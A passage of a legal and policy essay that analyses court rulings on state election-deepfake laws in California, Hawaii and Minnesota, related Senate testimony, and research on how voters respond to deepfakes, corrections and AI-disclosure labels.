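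California's governor signed AB 2839 on 17 September 2024, and Kohls sued the same day, according to an early order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2024). The law banned digitally altered media that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person and was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered some fakes about election officials and voting equipment. Judge John Mendez suspended the law on 2 October 2024 and ruled it unconstitutional on 29 August 2025 in the court's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

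Mendez agreed with Potter that the state had a compelling interest. California's legislators had pointed to real cases, including robocalls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary in which a voice like Joe Biden's told people not to vote. Cohn had seen no evidence of a serious threat in 2023, before those calls happened.

On most other points Mendez agreed with arguments like Cohn's. The law went beyond fraud because it required neither reliance nor actual injury, and beyond defamation because likely harm was enough. Any recipient could sue, even over a repost. Mendez thought California should have tried existing law, fact-checking and counterspeech first, or at least written a narrower law. He suggested limiting it to lies about when, where and how to vote, or allowing only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue.

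The last suggestion resembles Potter's private right of action. Some of the law's other defects came from features that Potter had not asked for. Mendez found that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it punished only fakes that hurt a candidate. He also found "electoral prospects" too vague, since a fake of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others. Potter wanted to drop the damage requirement from the misrepresentation ban, which would avoid both problems. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported California, compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials but conceded that it covered more. Mendez therefore did not decide whether a ban limited to impersonation would survive, but he would probably also ask its defenders why counterspeech was not enough.

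AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried a notice that the media had been manipulated for satire or parody. The state argued that the law did not cover satire anyway, because satire did not look authentic. But it had earlier told the court that a voter could have mistaken the Harris video for a real one, and at a later hearing its lawyer would not say whether the video broke the law.

California wanted the label rule reviewed under exacting scrutiny, the test on which Potter's case for disclaimers depends, but Mendez applied strict scrutiny. The size rules would have made the label fill the screen in many videos, and he wrote that a compulsory label for parody "would kill the joke". He also refused to keep the label rule without the rest of the law, because on its own it would have applied to comedians but not to people who meant to deceive.

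Mendez added that compelled disclosure would trigger strict scrutiny even in campaign finance, which is hard to reconcile with the less demanding test in *Citizens United*. His conclusion about satire does not depend on that remark, and it does not necessarily rule out requiring a notice on a paid ad that passes for real footage.

The order protects only Kohls and his fellow plaintiffs. Mendez ruled separately that month on AB 2655, which would have made platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). His *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2025) barred California from enforcing the law against X and the video site Rumble. He relied on Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post, and did not decide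 the free speech claims. The ruling therefore has little bearing on Potter's proposals, which concerned the people behind the fakes.

### Hawaii

The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site that had joined Kohls's case in California, also sued in Hawaii. Its co-plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs that announced the end of free speech and demanded labels on satire. Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law on 30 January 2026, three days before its restrictions were to resume for that year's election. She explained her reasons in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

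Hawaii's legislators had avoided two of the weaknesses that Cohn found in S. 2770. Their law applied only from February of an election year until the general election, and it covered any "digital technology", not just AI. The broader wording backfired because the law did not define the phrase, and Park agreed with the plaintiffs that it could include any alteration of an image, however minor. She gave little weight to the law's other conditions, which would exclude ordinary colour correction because it does not show a person doing something that never happened. A law limited to AI leaves out older kinds of fakery, but after her ruling, one that covers every digital tool invites the objection that it applies to nearly every modern picture.

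Cohn's warning about private messages proved right when the state's lawyer conceded that the law applied to a direct message seen by only one person. The law also punished anyone who recklessly disregarded a risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. Park found that standard too subjective for speakers or prosecutors to apply. S. 2770 required knowledge, and Potter had spoken of people who "intentionally defraud voters", so neither the bill nor Potter's wording had quite this flaw.

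Hawaii also argued that no reasonable viewer would believe satire. Park was unconvinced, because people had mistaken the Bee's articles for real news and the law contained no exemption for satire. The plaintiffs could have avoided liability by adding a disclaimer, but on a video it had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as any others. Park quoted Mendez's line that a disclaimer would kill the joke.

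Like Mendez, she accepted that the state had a compelling interest but held that it had less restrictive options. Hawaii's own expert agreed that media literacy would help people spot deepfakes, and objected mainly that it would take more resources than a ban. The holding on less restrictive options is the part of both rulings that most threatens Potter's proposed ban, because better drafting would not fix the problem. Both are trial court decisions, and as of December 2026 there is no sign that an appeals court has ruled on either.

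### Minnesota

Simon had told the senators that Minnesota had recently passed a law similar to the federal bills. The law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake without the consent of the person shown in order to injure a candidate or influence an election. The consent rule protects candidates who translate their own ads, whom S. 2770 did not protect. The law defines a deepfake as a representation "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows real speech or conduct, as quoted by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents Kohls and Franson in their challenge.

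Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend the law in January 2025, and the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld her decision on 9 February 2026. Neither court decided whether the law is constitutional. The appeals judges held that Kohls lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because his labelled parodies would not fool a reasonable person and so were not deepfakes. Mealey's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026) reported that Franson, who had shared the video without a label, did have standing. But she had waited 16 months to ask for an order against the law, and Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that she was denied the order because of the delay.

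The ruling suggests that a legislature can also protect satire by defining deepfakes to exclude obvious jokes, so that no court has to decide what counts as satire. But Kohls was safe only because he used a label, and Mendez had held that California could not require satirists to use one. The approach does little for the Babylon Bee, which refuses to label its satire.

X challenged the law separately. In July 2025 the court paused X's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal ended but let X argue that Section 230 overrides the law, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). Judge Provinzino then denied X an early ruling in its favor because X had not shown that the law could harm it, as Weld reported in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (2025).

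On 9 March 2026, Kohls and Franson asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear their case, according to the institute's case page, *Kohls v. Ellison*. If a court reaches the constitutional question, Minnesota will have to deal with *281 Care Committee v. Arneson*, a 2014 decision in which the Eighth Circuit rejected the state's earlier ban on knowingly false claims about ballot questions. Minnesota had argued that common sense shows such lies can change an election. The judges dismissed this as "mere conjecture" in a passage that Cohn quoted to the Senate. Potter told Klobuchar that research showed how hard it is to rebut a convincing fake, but that "we intuitively know" it anyway. Under the 2014 decision, Minnesota would need to present the research rather than rely on intuition.

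## Counterspeech, existing law and labels

Research could save Minnesota's ban only if it showed that a deepfake still does harm after voters hear the truth. Cohn doubted that governments could show this. He told the senators that in more than ten years as a First Amendment lawyer he had rarely met a falsehood that the truth could not effectively answer. In his written statement, he again relied on *281 Care Committee v. Arneson*, the 2014 decision against Minnesota's earlier law, in which the judges wrote of politics that "there is no greater arena wherein counterspeech is at its most effective".

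That sentence states a legal presumption, which the government has to overcome with evidence, and it came from a dispute about ballot questions. Opponents of a school-funding measure can answer a false figure with the correct one, but a candidate shown in a deepfake may be able to offer only a denial. Potter made a similar point when he answered Klobuchar. He imagined a secret recording in which a candidate seems to make racist and misogynist remarks, and he expected voters to trust their own eyes over the candidate's claim that it was all fake.

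Cohn acknowledged that there may be no time for counterspeech just before an election. He thought the period in which a reply would come too late was probably getting shorter, because a correction can now spread as fast as a lie.

### The Warren experiment

Merkley told Cohn about a 2020 study in which 85 percent of viewers found deepfakes credible. Wiley later cited a RAND study in which roughly a third to a half of more than 2,500 people took a deepfake to be accurate. Cohn answered Merkley with an unnamed 2021 study of a fake Elizabeth Warren video. It was almost certainly an early version of *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* by Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025). They made their own Warren video, and Klobuchar described a different one at the hearing.

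In the autumn of 2020, researchers showed 5,724 Americans a news feed resembling Facebook's, with real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. For some people, the feed included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a skit by an impersonator. Others saw an ordinary attack ad or nothing false. The video and the text each deceived 42 percent of the people who saw them, and the audio deceived 44 percent, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video also made people think worse of Warren, but not significantly more than the other fakes or the attack ad did.

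These results support Cohn's view that deepfakes are not a unique threat and his objection that a ban limited to AI leaves out equally harmful speech. They provide little evidence about counterspeech, because the study compared kinds of fakes rather than fakes with and without a reply. A video that deceives two people in five is still a problem, even if a made-up news story deceives as many.

Cohn also said the study showed that digital literacy and political knowledge "uniformly increased" people's ability to spot deepfakes, which was too strong. In the news feed, people who knew more about politics did no better than anyone else. They did better only in a second experiment, when the researchers asked everyone to pick out the fakes among eight videos, and even then they judged only about five correctly. Voters scrolling through their phones are rarely asked to look for fakes. People with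 high digital literacy did improve the most in the second task, but that doesn't mean Congress can teach the skill. Barari and colleagues found that giving people information or reminding them to think about accuracy only sometimes weakened the deepfakes' effects.

In the second experiment, people also misjudged real videos. This bears on the liar's dividend, the advantage a dishonest person gains when the existence of fakes makes real recordings easier to deny. Half of the Republicans but only a fifth of the Democrats believed that a real leaked clip of Barack Obama was authentic. A candidate's supporters may therefore readily accept a denial, whether or not it is true.

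### Warnings and corrections

More recent experiments have tested what happens when people learn that a video is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested a case close to Potter's example. They showed people a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admits taking a bribe. In one experiment, 32 of the 37 people who saw the deepfake without a warning judged him guilty because of what he said in it, as did 16 of the 34 who first read that the video was a deepfake. In a control group, where noise covered the incriminating words, 5 of 48 did.

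A second video, of a vegan influencer who seems to confess to eating meat, gave a similar result. The share of viewers who believed the confession fell from 88 percent without a warning to 56 percent with one. Half of the warned viewers who said they knew the video was fake relied on it anyway.

The groups were small, and the people in the videos were fictional, so viewers had nothing else to judge the official by. Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out that some viewers treated the confession as part of a story they had been asked to assess. The effect also appeared in a larger study by Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, whose first experiment had 1,250 participants. They showed British participants a fake podcast clip in which a witness accuses a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A warning made people less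 likely to think the politician guilty, but they were still more likely to think so than people who had not seen the clip.

Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026) describes a study by Michael Hameleers and colleagues that used deepfakes of real politicians and tested corrections as well as warnings. The study followed more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands over a week in 2021. Americans watched a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, appeared to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. Viewers found it much less believable than a genuine speech, and an immediate fact-check made them believe it even less. But their opinion of Pelosi fell, and the fact-check did not repair it. Media literacy advice before the video had almost no effect. Most of the damage had faded by the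 end of the week.

Potter was therefore largely right that a denial doesn't cancel what people have seen, though he was wrong to expect that most would believe the recording. Under strict scrutiny, a less restrictive alternative has to be effective, so these experiments give a government better evidence than the "common sense" Minnesota offered in 2014. But they support a narrower ban than the one in S. 2770. If most of the harm fades within a week, the case for a ban is strongest in the last days before an election, and Cohn conceded that a reply in that period may come too late.

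None of these experiments measured votes. Cohn wrote that polarised voters are unlikely to abandon their own candidate over damaging material. Hameleers and colleagues found that the politicians' supporters lowered their ratings the most, which counts against Cohn's argument, but supporters who think less of a candidate may still vote for them.

### The ban on fraudulent misrepresentation

A new ban is also harder to justify if existing law covers the worst deepfakes. The federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, 52 U.S.C. 30124, has two main parts. The first forbids federal candidates and their staff and agents from falsely speaking or acting for another candidate or party, but only when the message is "damaging". Potter wanted Congress to remove both limits. The second forbids anyone from pretending to act for a candidate or party in order to raise money, and it doesn't require damage.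 Congress added the second part in the 2002 campaign finance law, whose drafters Potter had advised.

Merkley asked Potter whether a candidate would break current law by using a completely falsified image of an opponent saying something they never said. Potter thought so, and said he had urged the FEC to make this clear. In his written statement, however, he called the statute too narrow. These positions are compatible because Merkley asked only about candidates, and the statute's largest gap concerns everyone else. A super PAC that clones a candidate's voice to attack that candidate falls outside the statute's first part, and outside the second unless it pretends to raise money for the candidate or a party.

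Even for candidates, Potter's answer went beyond what the statute clearly covers. The statute forbids candidates to misrepresent *themselves* as acting for a rival. A campaign that puts its own name on an ad containing a fake depiction of a rival is lying about that rival, but arguably not pretending to act for them. The images of Trump hugging Fauci are an example, since the campaign that used them did not claim that Trump had made the ad.

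If Potter's reading is correct, Cohn can argue that the government should enforce the law it already has against candidates before it asks for another. If the reading is wrong, the need for a new law is greater, but Potter can no longer say that his ban simply extends an old rule to more people. Extending the statute would also revive the dispute about fraud. The FEC has held since 2002 that a violation does not require proof that anyone relied on the misrepresentation or suffered a loss, and the Massachusetts court in *Lucas* refused to treat a law without those requirements as a fraud law.

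The FEC deadlocked over Public Citizen's petition in summer 2023, as Klobuchar mentioned at the hearing. On 19 September 2024 it declined to write a new regulation and issued an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency reads a statute without changing it. According to the rule, the ban applies whatever technology someone uses, including AI. This gave Potter the clarification he wanted, though not through the formal rulemaking he had asked for. Only Congress can extend the ban to super PACs or remove the word "damaging".

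The agency then lost its quorum at the end of April 2025. It needs four commissioners to write rules or open investigations, so it could no longer revise its position or enforce it. Potter had already called its enforcement slow while it still had a quorum.

Regulators and prosecutors applied other existing laws to the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire, which reached about 20,000 people according to Washington University in St. Louis. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. But in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. Regulators were able to punish this deepfake without a deepfake law, but only because it was sent by telephone, since the same recording posted on social media would have had no caller ID to falsify.

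### Defamation and rules that ignore the tool

Chilson preferred to regulate harmful results rather than the tools that produce them. He asked Fischer why restrictions should cover only AI if the worry was deceptive content. In his written statement, he gave the example of defamation law, which treats a malicious lie the same way however the speaker made it. He pointed to Fox News's $787 million settlement with the voting-machine company Dominion over false claims about the 2020 election.

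Defamation law fits damaging deepfakes in some respects. A candidate who sues must prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This requirement defeats many politicians' lawsuits, but someone who fabricates a confession knows the candidate never made it. An invented racist remark would also clearly harm the candidate's reputation. Cohn accepted that a substantial amount of the material covered by S. 2770 might be defamatory.

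The larger difficulty is time. Dominion sued Fox in March 2021 and settled in April 2023, and a candidate's suit that took that long would end well after the election. Courts are also very reluctant to order someone to stop speaking before a trial has established that the speech is unlawful. Potter wanted candidates to be able to get such an order quickly, which would be more useful to them than damages but also more open to constitutional challenge. Neither remedy does much against an anonymous poster the candidate cannot find.

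Chilson argued persuasively that a law should treat a skilled impersonator and a cloned voice alike, but that principle is consistent with restricting both or neither. The FEC's interpretive rule follows it, and so would Potter's proposed extension of the misrepresentation ban, which Chilson did not discuss.

### The constitutional case for labels

Labels restrict speech less than a ban, and Potter had a stronger precedent for them. In *Citizens United*, a conservative group wanted to advertise its film criticizing Hillary Clinton. The Supreme Court upheld the disclaimer rules for the ads, reasoning partly that disclaimers avoid confusion by making clear that a candidate or party did not pay for an ad. Potter wanted to apply the same reasoning to labels disclosing that a speaker is fake.

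Cohn argued in his written statement that the Supreme Court had accepted narrower reasons for requiring disclosure than a general wish to inform voters. For election ads, the accepted reason was to let voters know an ad's source. He thought the use of AI was no more relevant to voters than the brand of camera. He also cited *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), in which the Court overturned a $100 fine on Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out leaflets against a school tax without putting her name on all of them. The Court held that a state could not make a writer add information merely because voters might find it relevant.

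*McIntyre* supports Cohn's argument less than he suggested. The leaflets in that case omitted their author's name, so the ruling does not distinguish between disclosing who wrote a message and disclosing how it was made. It mainly protects individuals who hand out their own leaflets, and the Court later upheld disclaimers on an organisation's broadcast ads. A label law that applied to everyone who shared a clip would conflict with *McIntyre* far more than one limited to paid advertising.

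The comparison with a camera is fair for software that removes background noise, but not for a cloned voice, because knowing who is speaking includes knowing whether it is really the candidate. A label stating that the voice is not the candidate's would therefore fit *Citizens United* well, but one stating only that the sponsor used AI would fit poorly.

Potter described his disclosure proposal in both narrow and broad terms. He told the senators that voters should know when AI had "materially altered or falsified" an ad. His written statement also covered content "otherwise influenced" by AI, which could include a script that began as a list of ideas from ChatGPT. He used the word "materially" there too, but a campaign lawyer would have trouble saying when influence becomes material.

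Chilson's objection applies to this wording. Because so much ordinary editing uses AI, he expected campaigns to label everything, so viewers would learn nothing about which ads were truthful. The notices would also take up space in small online ads. He pointed out that the FEC had taken twelve years to adapt its existing disclaimers to the internet. Potter cited the same delay as a reason for Congress to act sooner. Cohn added that deceptive ads become harder to spot if honest ads carry the same notice.

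Klobuchar largely accepted this criticism. In her closing remarks she called the question of what disclaimers should cover the "most eye opening" part of the hearing, but she did not want disclaimers to replace the removal of outright fakes. In 2024 she and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced S. 3875, which required a notice only when AI had "substantially generated" an ad. In a letter for Campaign Legal Center, Potter endorsed the bill and explained that it covered television, telephone and digital ads.

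The bill's exemption for minor edits, such as resizing an image, covered most of Chilson's examples. But the labeling requirement still depended on how much AI had contributed, not on whether anything in the ad was false. An AI-generated sunrise behind a slogan could need a label, while a fake of a candidate that a skilled editor made without AI would not.

### How viewers respond to labels

By October 2024, twenty states had rules on AI in political ads, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Researchers at New York University tested labels by showing more than 1,000 people ads by fictional candidates. Scott Brennen, who led the work, said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that the labels hurt the candidates who used AI. Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political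 Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds* reported that labels on attack ads hurt the attacker more than the target. This effect might deter deceptive attacks, but it also hurt candidates who had used AI harmlessly. Participants from both parties still preferred a label whenever an ad used AI.

Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that a study by the political consultants' foundation found that a label raised distrust even when the ad contained no AI content. Consultants have an interest in fewer labels, but the New York University result for harmless uses was similar. These findings make broad labelling harder to defend in court, because a notice that damages an honest ad burdens its sponsor more than a line saying who paid for it.

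A general notice may also hurt the sponsor without protecting viewers, because people who distrust a sponsor can still be persuaded by its message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,601 Americans for *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* and found that the labels did not make the messages less persuasive.

More specific wording seems to work better. In the experiments with the bribery video, a general reminder that deepfakes exist did not help people recognise the fake and made them less willing to believe the genuine version, so Clark and Lewandowsky advised against general warnings. A warning about the particular video did help people recognise the fake. When the researchers wrongly attached that warning to the genuine video, it made many people doubt that video too, so a specific label has to be accurate. These results give more support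 to Potter's more detailed disclaimer, which would explain what the AI depicted or imitated, than to his basic one.

Disclosure also matters to the consultants who make the ads. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 68 percent of Republican consultants thought it ethical to make an ad entirely with AI if the public was told, compared with 56 percent of Democratic and 41 percent of nonpartisan consultants. Without disclosure, the figures fell to 20, 11 and 6 percent. But if a label reduces trust in a candidate, campaigns have a reason to leave it out, so a voluntary norm may not last without a law.

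It is harder to establish how many voters AI ads deceive. After the 2024 election, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) wrote in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* that the predicted catastrophe had not happened, but that poor disclosure in political advertising made firm conclusions difficult. A disclosure rule would let researchers find these ads and study their effects, and would help supply the evidence that judges have demanded from states defending a ban.
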